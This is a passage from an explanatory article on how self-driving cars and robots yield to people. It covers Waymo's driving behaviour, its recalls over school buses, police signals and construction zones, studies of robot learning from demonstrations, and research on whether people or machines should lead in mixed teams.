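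David Margines, another Waymo product director, had expected a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and getting passengers to their destinations in a reasonable time, according to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports Margines as saying that the company found no such trade-off, because "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable".

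The drone kept people yielding by being less predictable. This is compatible with the other finding, because a car that takes its turn whenever it has right-of-way is predictable but still hard to exploit.

Some of the reported changes went further. SFist describes Waymo cars that start rolling forward when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road, which is technically against the rules. One pedestrian told Bindley that a car began accelerating as soon as he was past the front of it. Bindley also describes a car at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and says police pulled over another for an illegal U-turn. A regular passenger was happier because the cars could now cope with downtown traffic. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road.

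In December 2025 Bindley reported that, by Waymo's figures, its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. By September 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of crash, the cars went from 9 crashes to 5 for every 100 that human drivers would have had, so assertive driving is unlikely to have caused a large rise in serious crashes.

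But these figures compare Waymo with human drivers, not the assertive cars with the more passive ones. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) discusses safety research that makes the same comparison. A cumulative crash rate also responds slowly to change. If a fleet drove 100 million miles at one crash rate and then 20 million at a rate 50% higher, its overall rate would rise by only about 8%.

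Crash totals also leave out near misses. A CNN investigation described in Maxwell (2026), *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, though the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving. To isolate the effect of assertive driving, Waymo would have to publish crash and near-miss rates from before and after the change, for the same streets and kinds of trip.

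### What people do on real streets

Drivers cut in more closely in front of Waymo's cars than in front of human-driven ones. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings that Waymo had released for research to compare 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven ones.

| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
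|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will give way, or they may have learned that it brakes smoothly and concluded, correctly, that a shorter gap is safe. They think the higher speed of drivers who cut in front of Waymo cars supports the first explanation, because it suggests that these drivers expect the car to make room.

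Speed could also explain the smaller gaps, without drivers taking advantage of the machine. A driver who cuts in while going 6.9 km/h faster than the car behind pulls away from it by almost 2 metres every second, and so needs less space to begin with. The difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared cases in which the car behind was travelling at similar speeds, but that comparison didn't control for how much faster the driver cutting in was going. Alhuraish and colleagues add that Waymo's cars leave more room ahead of them, which may make close cut-ins possible.

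Alhuraish and colleagues note that other researchers have found that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. This fits the idea that drivers trust the cars' smooth braking, since someone following behind doesn't need the car to give way. The Waymo recordings come from a dataset described in 2021, so they can't show how drivers treat the more assertive cars.

Pedestrians in near-collisions seem to be more careful around automated cars than around ordinary ones. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, extracted dangerous encounters from recordings made in six US cities. They trained one model to imitate pedestrians facing a self-driving car with visible sensors and another to imitate pedestrians facing ordinary cars. The simulated pedestrians reacted sooner, crossed more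 slowly and yielded more often when facing the self-driving car.

This is evidence against widespread exploitation, but it has a large gap because Pu and colleagues selected encounters that were already dangerous. Their data might therefore miss the behaviour Millard-Ball predicted, in which a pedestrian confidently steps out in front of a car and the car brakes early. The yielding rates also come from encounters that the models generated, not from a direct count on the street. However, Pu and colleagues cite earlier observations of ordinary crossings in which pedestrians hesitated because they couldn't tell what an automated car would do, or waited until it slowed down.

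Robotaxi passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) described the driving as overly cautious, which left the cars vulnerable to other vehicles cutting them off. Passengers can easily see this happen, but they can't tell how often the same drivers would have cut off a human driver.

People often help robots move along pavements. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews video studies in which bystanders cleared space for robots and adjusted their own movements, although children sometimes played with a robot's sensors and got in its way. It also describes self-driving cars that seemed to be waiting for another driver, then moved off just as that driver did. A driver who goes ahead of such a car may have misread it rather than taken advantage of it. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) notes that only a few recent field studies have examined robots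 on busy streets.

### A test that could settle it

None of these studies measures how often people take the machine's turn, and whether they do so more as they get used to it. A robotaxi company could find out by comparing two policies. Its cars would give way whenever anyone contested their right-of-way under the first policy, and go when they had right-of-way and could do so safely under the second. Under both, the cars would still brake for anyone in their path.

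The company would need to assign the policies at random to separate towns or districts and keep them in place for months. Assigning them to individual cars wouldn't work, because people can't tell two identical cars apart and would learn how the fleet behaves as a whole. Human-driven cars with similar cameras could record how often people take someone else's turn in the same places.

If people are exploiting the cars, they should take the cars' turns more and more often where the cars always yield, but not where the cars use their right-of-way. If people just trust the cars to brake, they should leave shorter gaps in front of the cars in both places, but not take the cars' turns more often.

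## Whether machines can tell whom to yield to, and for how long

A car that goes whenever it has right-of-way must also detect when it must yield. Waymo's cars got this wrong in 2025 and 2026 around school buses, police officers and roadworks, where the law is fairly clear about what a driver must do.

To yield correctly, a machine has to recognise that someone has a claim, rank that claim against its other aims, and remember it until it ends. People can write some of this down in advance. "Stay stopped while the school bus is flashing its red lights" is a complete rule with a clear ending. But the software still has to work out from camera images that a yellow shape is a school bus and that its lights are flashing. Engineers usually train it to do this with examples, because nobody can list every way a bus might look. A failure to yield can therefore come from a bad rule, an error in interpreting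 the images, or both.

### Why stopped cars drove past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, explains why a car might yield to a school bus and then drive on. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On August 20, 2025, it released a version that changed how the car predicts what other road users will do. The new version could classify a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way.

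These cars had recognised the bus, since they were already stopping for it. They failed because the software ranked clearing the way for a priority vehicle above staying still for children. The prediction method triggered the failure by wrongly identifying the car as in the way.

The feature for clearing the way was older than the August release, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the new prediction method. A bad ranking can stay hidden for a long time if the errors that expose it are rare. Suppose the old method misclassified a car as blocking a bus at one in 10,000 stops, and the new method at one in 100. Over 5,000 stops, the same ranking would cause less than one violation on average with the old method and about 50 with the new one. Tests of the ranking before August might therefore have found nothing wrong.

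The first known case came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went past the extended stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, after they noticed cars were passing buses more often. The company installed new software on all the affected cars between November 5 and 17, and in December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 police citations to the fault, all from September 25 to November 14, and reported no collisions.

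The new software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus. Censi and colleagues' rulebooks make this kind of ranking explicit. The change should work even when the car wrongly predicts that it is blocking the bus, so it is a more reliable fix than improving the prediction alone.

### Violations after the repair

School officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least five violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The NTSB, the US crash investigator, is examining incidents there on January 12 and 14, 2026. The second involved a bus on a special-needs route.

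On November 6, 2026, the road-safety agency NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools had recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

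Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The blog also notes that the query is not a finding against the company and that the total number of incidents is still not public.

Without that total, it is hard to tell from "most" whether the repair helped. The original fault was active for about eight weeks before the repair was complete, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. If 12 violations happened in the first 8 weeks and 25 in the next 50, most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.5 to 0.5. Waymo's fleet also grew during that time. But a complete repair of the only fault should have brought the number close to zero.

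The later violations may have a different cause. In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA described the incident that prompted its first investigation, in which a car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and passed in front of it. A car in that position has an unusual view of the bus and might not recognise that the bus's signals apply to it. Changing the ranking would not help with that. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the causes. Until it does, nobody outside Waymo can say which step failed.

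### An officer the car could no longer see

A school bus signals continuously until the driver switches off the lights, but a police officer directing traffic may hold up a hand for a moment, turn to face another road, and expect the first line of cars to stay stopped. Drivers have to remember the instruction after the gesture has ended.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because of failures of this kind. A car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision occurred, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the cars on November 6, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

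The car had recognised the officer and ranked the officer's directions highly enough to follow them. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the most likely explanation is a memory failure, in which the software stopped treating the instruction as binding once it lost sight of the officer. Waymo's public statement doesn't describe the fault in enough detail to confirm this.

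The updating method from the crossing example could make a car lose track of an officer within seconds. In this invented case, the software assigns a 98% probability to an officer directing traffic. In any given second, the cameras have a 10% chance of missing an officer who is in plain view. A lorry then pulls up between the officer and the car. If the software doesn't allow for the lorry, it treats each second without a sighting as evidence that the officer has gone.

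| Seconds without a sighting | Confidence if the software ignores the lorry | Confidence if it allows for the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 83% | 98% |
| 2 | 33% | 98% |
| 3 | 5% | 98% |

A car that accounts for the lorry blocking its view keeps waiting, because failing to see the officer is not evidence that the officer has gone.

The car shouldn't wait forever, though. Officers finish their work and leave, sometimes while a vehicle is blocking the car's view. If there is a 1% chance each second that the officer has stopped directing traffic, the car's estimate of the probability that the officer is still directing it should fall to about 89% after 10 seconds and 54% after a minute. By then it would make sense to edge forward for a better view or ask remote staff, though during the San Francisco blackout some cars waited a long time for an answer. The school-bus rule specifies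 what ends the duty to wait, but traffic directed by hand has no such clear ending, so a designer has to estimate how long an instruction lasts.

The car also has to decide whose instructions count. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. Stopping for an impostor usually loses a few seconds, but driving through a red light for one could kill somebody. A car could therefore stop for almost anyone who holds up a hand, but require much stronger evidence, such as a uniform and a police car nearby, before it obeys a signal to go. Pranksters could still delay cars by raising a hand, and machines that always give way have the same weakness.

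### A moving roadblock and closed lanes

Police in California sometimes slow freeway traffic by weaving a patrol car across the lanes with its lights on so that nobody can pass. This maneuver, called a rolling roadblock or traffic break, gives crews time to clear debris or an accident ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the first one he met because the officer's intention seemed obvious.

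In November 2026, a Waymo car tried to get past a rolling roadblock. Rivers reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. There was no sign or signal to stay back, so the car had to infer the instruction from how the patrol car moved. The known facts fit two explanations. The car may have failed to recognise the instruction, or it may have recognised a police vehicle and still prioritised getting past a slow obstacle.

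California banned Waymo from driving on freeways soon afterwards. According to Rivers, a spokesperson for the Department of Motor Vehicles gave "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" as the main reason, rather than the roadblock. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that the department described the car that tried to pass the patrol car separately from three that entered construction zones near Burlingame. Waymo then stopped its freeway service across the country.

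Entering a closed lane is a different error from disobeying an officer. The crew decided to close the lane hours earlier, so the car only has to recognize the cones, much as it recognizes a road sign. An officer makes decisions in real time and can change them. A car could become very good at recognizing cones and still be unable to interpret a patrol car weaving across the road.

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 for entering freeway construction zones, sometimes at speed. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp closures and drove past the signs. It lists seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, in which cars drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the cars in those seven events were "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, failing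 to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The June update was meant to improve both recognition and ranking. It made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which is a sensible precaution because it doesn't require certainty. The update also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when they detect a possible construction zone. They might not detect a rolling roadblock on an open stretch of freeway as one.

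Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, and three times on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It issued a new recall in November before it had finished a remedy, and kept its cars off freeways while it worked on one. A second recall for much the same behaviour suggests that the June update missed some situations in which recognition or ranking fails.

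The failures are spread across all three steps.

| Failure | Step that failed |
|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Ranking, triggered by a wrong prediction |
| School buses after the repair | Not yet established |
| Officer hidden from view | Probably remembering |
| Rolling roadblock | Recognising or ranking |
| Construction zones, Phoenix | Recognising |
| Construction zones, Bay Area | Recognising, ranking or both |

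### Teaching robots to back away

Robots can also learn to yield by copying people. Nobody then has to write a rule for each situation, but the robot will learn whatever its demonstrators do, including things they didn't intend to teach.

For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected 164 hours of demonstrations with a two-armed robot. One person steered the arms with hand controllers while a partner worked at the same table. The 60 tasks fell into three groups. In some, the partner and the robot did one job together. For example, the robot dusted a shelf as the partner lifted things off it. In others, they did separate jobs in the same space, and in the rest, the partner directed the robot by pointing or showing it what to do.

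In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the demonstrators stopped the robot's arms in place whenever the other person reached in. The robot trained on these demonstrations often collided with people. Song and colleagues then told the demonstrators to pull the arms back instead, and the newly trained robot learned to move away from an approaching person.

The paper doesn't explain why the robot learned so poorly from examples of pausing. A paused arm may look almost the same on camera as an arm about to continue, which would make it hard for the robot to learn when to stop. An arm moving back is a much clearer example. A paused arm also stays in the person's way. The finding is an observation made during development, without collision counts or a controlled comparison, so it is a useful warning to designers but weak evidence about how large the effect is.

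Gestures caused a similar problem. When the person pointed as soon as the task began during training, the trained robot started moving before it had seen anyone point, apparently because it could learn to succeed without using the gesture. Song and colleagues had people wait for varying times, up to 30 seconds, before pointing. A robot trained this way would wait up to four minutes for the signal.

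That goes impressively beyond what the robot saw in training, but remembering the hidden officer is a different skill. A robot waiting for someone to point can see from the current image that they haven't pointed yet. Once an officer is out of sight, the current image no longer contains the instruction, so the car has to keep a record of it.

For the main test, Song and colleagues trained two existing robot models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, on either the new demonstrations or matching ones recorded with nobody else at the table. They ran each trained model 20 times on each task and counted a run as a success only if the robot handled the objects correctly, followed the agreed order of steps and didn't touch the person or anything they were holding. For both models, the new demonstrations helped most when the person and the robot worked on separate jobs in the same space, where the robot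 most often had to give way. The new demonstrations made little difference when the robot served a doughnut, because the written instruction already specified which one to pick up.

These standards are demanding for a robot that has to yield repeatedly. In a box-packing task, the robot had to yield about three times per run. If it did so correctly 90% of the time and the attempts were independent, it would yield correctly all three times in only 73% of runs.

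Song and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to new tasks. They first trained π0.5 on other tasks from the collection, then on shelf dusting or waste sorting.

| Task | Trained on the task alone | Given general practice first |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf dusting | No more than 45% success, even with 200 demonstrations | 60% success with 100 demonstrations |
| Waste sorting | Needed 200 demonstrations | Did as well with 50 |

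If each success rate comes from 20 runs, as in the main test, the difference between 45% and 60% is three runs. The saving in waste sorting is more relevant to yielding, because in that task the robot has to keep out of the person's way. All the demonstrations came from one laboratory with ten people, and the robot never had to choose between two people with competing claims.

This method still depends on a written rule, but the rule is in the demonstrators' instructions rather than the robot's software. Song and colleagues told the demonstrators to put human safety first and to pull back whenever a collision was near. The robot learned when and how to do this from their examples, but people had already ranked safety above finishing the job.

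### Doors, corners and gestures

Researchers can test whether a robot yields by having people act out the same encounter many times. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (Pirk, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes five such encounters for robots that move around buildings, and the behaviour expected in each.

| Encounter | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Person and robot approach head-on | Move aside early |
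| Their paths cross and the person keeps walking | Slow down, stop and wait until the person has gone |
| Their paths cross, both stop, and the person waves the robot on | Go first |
| They meet at a narrow doorway | Go first if it arrives first, otherwise wait outside |
| They meet suddenly at a blind corner | Stop and give way, or avoid the meeting by anticipating it |

After each run, the person rates statements such as "The robot got in my way" from 1 to 5. Pirk and colleagues reverse the scores for negative statements, so a higher average means better behaviour. They ran each encounter ten times in each of two places, using a standard planner that steers the robot towards its destination.

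The doorway received the lowest ratings, averaging 1.9 and 1.7 in the two places. When people waved the robot on, they mostly disagreed that it had followed their command, rating that statement 2.2 in one place and 1.4 in the other. At a blind corner, the robot drove onto someone's foot. An onlooker would hardly have noticed, but the person gave strongly negative ratings. This is a good reason to ask the people involved as well as count visible collisions.

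The doorway rule is harder to program than it sounds because the robot has to predict who will arrive first. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the door and moving at 0.8 m/s, while a person is 3.5 metres away and walking at 1.4 m/s. Both should arrive in 2.5 seconds, so an error of just 0.1 m/s in the person's estimated speed changes what the robot should do. If the person is really walking at 1.5 m/s, they will get there first and the robot should wait, but at 1.3 m/s the robot should go.

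A designer could program the robot to go first only if it expects to arrive at least a second before the person. Most small errors in its estimate would then make it wait unnecessarily, which is usually better than blocking the doorway. But two robots with this rule could end up waiting for each other, and so could a robot and a polite person.

Pirk and colleagues also recorded 300 expert demonstrations of the head-on encounter and trained a neural network on them to suggest points for the robot to steer through. The ordinary planner then worked out how to reach those points. Over 20 runs each, people rated the ordinary planner 2.2 on average and the combined system 4.3. This is a large improvement, but only in the encounter the network was trained on, so it doesn't show that the robot would also behave better at a door.

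People in scripted tests like these already know what should happen. In the head-on encounter, the person knows from the instructions when to start walking and that the robot should yield. Scripting makes the results easier to repeat, and Pirk and colleagues got similar ratings from three people. But it also removes much of the ambiguity that makes yielding difficult outside a laboratory, where a person may hesitate at a doorway, change their mind or stop to talk to someone.

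### Whether human drivers do any better

Human drivers pass school buses and misread police signals too, so some machine errors might be acceptable if people make more of them. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, made a version of this argument when the company announced its school-bus recall. He said Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but also that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

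A fair comparison would count how often self-driving cars and human drivers illegally pass a bus for every hundred stopped buses they meet, on similar roads and at similar times of day. Crash rates are the wrong measure here because they leave out near misses, including a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone.

Waymo may have some of these figures. According to its filing, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give the rates. BGR reports Waymo's claim that the November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The claim could be true, since people often drive distracted or in a hurry. But outsiders can't check it without the rates, and the violations after the update make it harder to accept on trust.

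Even if the rates were equal, the errors might not be equally dangerous. A driver who speeds past a bus gives children little reason to think it is safe to cross, but a car that stops first and then drives off may have already led a child to step out. In Markkula and colleagues' terms, stopping communicates that the car is giving way.

Machine errors also spread differently from human ones. A bad driver affects only the buses they meet, but Waymo's August release put the same fault into every affected car. The company could then repair them all in 12 days, faster than any campaign has ever improved human driving. Such fast repair gives a fleet an advantage if the company finds the right fault, but a much smaller one if other faults remain.

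### Separating a bad rule from a bad estimate

The school-bus failure involved both a ranking that people had designed and a wrong prediction. Waymo reports results for three of the four possible combinations.

| | Earlier prediction method | Prediction method from August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | Fault did not appear | Cars drove past stopped buses |
| Corrected ranking | Not known | Some cars still passed buses |

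Waymo could test the missing combination by replaying its recordings of the later violations in simulation, with the corrected ranking and the earlier prediction method. If the simulated cars stayed stopped, the newer prediction method would still be contributing to the violations in a way the repair didn't cover.

A more direct test would check the rule separately from the car's estimates. Engineers could replay each violation in simulation and enter the true facts by hand: the vehicle is a school bus, its lights are flashing, its stop arm is out and it isn't trying to move. If the simulated car still drives on, the rule is wrong, but if it stays stopped, the real car had misjudged the situation. Suppose the correct facts kept the car stopped in 34 of 40 violations. Rewriting the rule could then prevent only the other 6, and Waymo would need to concentrate on recognition and prediction.

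The same simulation could test memory by letting the car see an officer's signal to stop and then hiding the officer for 1, 5 or 20 seconds. A car that obeys while the officer is visible but moves off once the officer is hidden has forgotten the instruction, while one that moves off when the officer is still visible has failed for some other reason.

For robots that learn from people, someone would need to repeat Song and colleagues' accidental discovery as a proper experiment. One robot would learn from demonstrators who pause and another from demonstrators who retreat, with the same tasks and number of demonstrations. A third would learn from the pausing demonstrators but also follow a written rule to pull its arms back whenever it detects a hand nearby. If the third robot avoided people as well as the second did, a rule could make up for poor teaching. If it retreated when it detected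 a hand but often failed to detect one, it would need better hand detection rather than a stricter rule.

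## Whether people want to lead, and whether teams do better when they do

Song and colleagues taught their robot to back away from people because they had decided that people should come first. Designers who make this choice may believe that people like to be in charge, or that teams work better when a person leads. Either belief could be true without the other. If workers enjoy planning a job but plan it badly, a designer has to decide how much speed or accuracy to give up for their satisfaction.

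### Handing out the work

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that put 24 people in charge of a small workshop. Each worked with a robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter, to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch and inspect each kit, then build it. The robot could only fetch, and took two minutes each time. The team had only two inspection stations, and had to finish building each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

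Everyone tried three ways of assigning the tasks, in varying order. In all three, the robot's scheduling software decided the sequence.

| Who assigned the tasks | Average planning time | Average assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s |
| The person chose their own, the robot assigned the rest | 108 s | 564 s |
| The person | 315 s | 582 s |

The team needed about 9 minutes for planning and assembly when the robot assigned the tasks and 15 when the person did. More than 80% of that difference came from planning, which people did on paper and for the first time. They might have got faster with practice, and a factory could reuse a good plan. The difference of about a minute in assembly time better measures how much worse their plans were.

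Gombolay and colleagues found that people were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks. They had expected people to like partial control best. One participant said that planning for three workers "was a headache for me". Another, who preferred to assign the tasks, said, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers."

When people chose tasks, they gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them. Gombolay and colleagues connect this to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own work will take and overestimate how long other people's will. In a second experiment, a human took the robot's place and worked at the same speed. People who chose only their own tasks then took on about 11% less work than the software would have given them. They may have trusted a human colleague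 with a fairer share.

The participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes with a robot that didn't threaten their jobs. Some of them suggested letting the robot assign tasks while a person kept the authority to override it, an arrangement the experiment didn't include.

### A robot that estimates who wants to lead

In *Task Selection and Planning in Human-Robot Collaborative Processes* (2022), Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues at the University of Waterloo designed a robot that adjusts to each person. The robot and the person can each choose their own tasks and assign tasks to the other. The robot estimates how much the person wants to follow, *f*, and how prone they are to mistakes, *e*, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates both estimates as it watches them work. It starts with an average *f* of 0.8, so it leads until the person shows that they would rather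 lead.

The robot then compares two costs for each task. Leaving out a penalty for taking back a task it has already given the person, they are:

cost of assigning it to the person = *f* × person's time + (1 − *f*) × penalty for directing someone who wants to lead

cost of doing it itself = robot's time + *e* × penalty for leaving an error-prone person without direction

Suppose a task would take the person 20 seconds and the robot 40, and the two penalties are 100 and 60.

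| Person | Cost of assigning it to them | Cost of the robot doing it | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to follow, accurate (*f* = 0.8, *e* = 0.1) | 36 | 46 | Assign it |
| Wants to lead, accurate (*f* = 0.2, *e* = 0.1) | 84 | 46 | Do it itself |
| Wants to lead, careless (*f* = 0.2, *e* = 0.8) | 84 | 88 | Assign it |

The real planner assigns all the tasks at once but makes the same trade-off. The robot follows a person's wish to lead until their mistakes outweigh it, and the penalties set by the designer determine when that happens.

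*Adapting to Human Preferences to Lead or Follow in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which an experimenter acted out four kinds of partner with a real robot. The experimenter and the robot had to fill 20 spots with coloured blocks, following a pattern that the experimenter had memorised.

| Behaviour | Wrong actions | Distance the person walked | Time |
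|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, accurate | 0 | 286 m | 7.65 min |
| Follows, forgetful | 2 | 300 m | 10.1 min |
| Leads, accurate | 0 | 180 m | 11.1 min |
| Leads, forgetful | 8 | 300 m | 13.1 min |

The accurate leader sent the slow robot to fetch distant blocks, which added about three and a half minutes to the job but spared the person 106 metres of walking. Whether that team did worse depends on whether you count the person's effort. Someone who knew the system acted out each behaviour once, so the figures illustrate how the robot works but don't show how people would behave.

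*Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024) analysed sessions with 48 people, nearly all students. Each had 45 seconds to memorise a pattern, then received a version with some of the colours left uncertain. They completed one pattern alone and three with a robot. Later they watched a video of themselves and explained what they had been trying to do.

In Noormohammadi-Asl's thesis, *Preference and Performance-Based Adaptive Task Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration*, 17 of the 48 participants wanted to lead, and another 20 wanted to collaborate with a slight preference for leading. Only seven leaned towards following, and four fitted none of these groups. Noormohammadi-Asl calls this a "dominant preference to lead the robot", although only about a third of the participants wanted to lead outright. On the hardest pattern, people chose fewer tasks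 for themselves and let the robot assign more. One person said of the robot, "Mentally, it can compensate for me, but physically, I can compensate for it".

People found the work less mentally demanding and less frustrating with the robot than alone. But everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The study also didn't test a robot that ignored people's preferences, so it can't show that adapting to those preferences helped.

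The Waterloo participants mostly wanted to lead, while Gombolay's mostly wanted the robot to lead. Much of the difference is probably due to what leading involved. In Gombolay's workshop it meant spending five minutes on a plan for three workers, but at Waterloo it meant choosing the next block on a tablet. People may want to lead when it is easy and hand over when it becomes a burden, which fits how the Waterloo participants behaved on the hardest pattern.

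People can also say they want one thing and choose another. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues describe a study of household robots in which people said they preferred more control. They did want it for booking a doctor's appointment, but they leaned towards letting the robot work by itself when it was only carrying biscuits to the living room.

### Leading without giving orders

A person can also lead just by starting work, if the robot adapts to what they do. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that watches the person's hands through a camera and listens to spoken requests. It scores each remaining task by multiplying several factors. A task the robot mustn't do yet, for example because the person is holding the object, scores zero. The robot then takes the task with the lowest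 score above zero.

Suppose a screwdriver and a wrench both belong in a drawer, and each starts with a score of 1. If the person says they will put the screwdriver away themselves, the system multiplies its score by 100, so the robot takes the wrench, which now has the lower score. If the person then puts the screwdriver away incorrectly, the system multiplies its score by 0.001, lowering it to 0.1. Other things being equal, the robot will now correct the screwdriver first. The person has the initiative, but the robot can redo work they had reserved for themselves.

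After testing the system with 14 people, Merlo and colleagues concluded that this approach could make collaboration intuitive and engaging without making the work feel more demanding. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reported an earlier experiment in which the task took less time and the robot got better ratings when it worked out which goal the person was pursuing and adapted to it. These results support letting people lead without making them write a plan, but they don't show that a team with a human leader does better than one with a good robot leader.

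### People as followers

*Adaptive Leader-Follower Behavior in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) studied people finding their way with a robot on a leash, a setup inspired by guide dogs, when the robot's interests seemed to conflict with their own. Those who led more often gave the collaboration lower ratings. Leading may have annoyed them, or they may have taken over because they were already unhappy with where the robot was going.

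People can also adapt to a machine that takes the lead. In *Follow the force* (Liu, Leib and Franklin, 2023), 11 people tilted a virtual board to roll a ball to a target. The person moved one end of the board and software moved the other. The software had two versions, and one responded six times as strongly to the ball as the other, so it tended to lead. In some rounds the person could feel the forces on the board through a handle.

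Feeling those forces improved coordination only when the person was following. A follower can use the partner's push to tell what to do next, but a leader needs it less, particularly when the partner never adapts, as in this study. The better coordination didn't make the pairs significantly faster.

Having clear roles may matter more than who fills them. Asia Research News' *The importance of a leader–follower relationship for performing tasks* describes a 2025 study in which two people used robot arms to carry a rod while keeping it level. When the rod's pivot was off-centre, one partner came to lead and the other to support, and pairs did better than individuals. No roles emerged with the pivot in the middle, and pairs did worse than individuals. Both partners were human, so the study doesn't show whether a machine should lead or support. Moving the pivot also changed the task, so the roles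 may not explain the whole difference.

Evidence from workplaces is mixed too. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues cite a warehouse study in which people picked more items when they led the robot but made fewer mistakes when they followed it. Leading people is also hard for robots. *LeadVLA* (2026) trains a robot to guide someone along a route while adapting its movement to that person. It outperformed the robot systems it was compared with but fell well short of human leaders when other people got in the way and it was unclear whom it should guide.

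### When people and AI decide together

Much of the evidence on mixed teams comes from tasks done on a screen. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did worse on decision-making tasks and significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

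This comparison is demanding. If people get 60% of cases right, AI gets 80% and the two together get 75%, the combination fails the test even though it does much better than people alone.

The results also depended on whether people or AI did the task better alone. According to MIT Sloan's summary, tasks that people do better than AI are among those where combining the two is most likely to work. Clark (2024) points out in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* that when people do worse than AI, giving them the final say can make the result worse. In one such task, spotting fake reviews, AI alone was 73% accurate.

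The person's overall accuracy matters less than which answers they change. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a person who is right 60% of the time replaces its answer in 30% of cases. If they pick those cases at random, the team's accuracy falls to 74%. But if they pick cases where the AI is right only 40% of the time, and still get 60% of them right, the team's accuracy rises to 86%. Letting people overrule the AI therefore makes a team more accurate when they can tell where the AI is weak.

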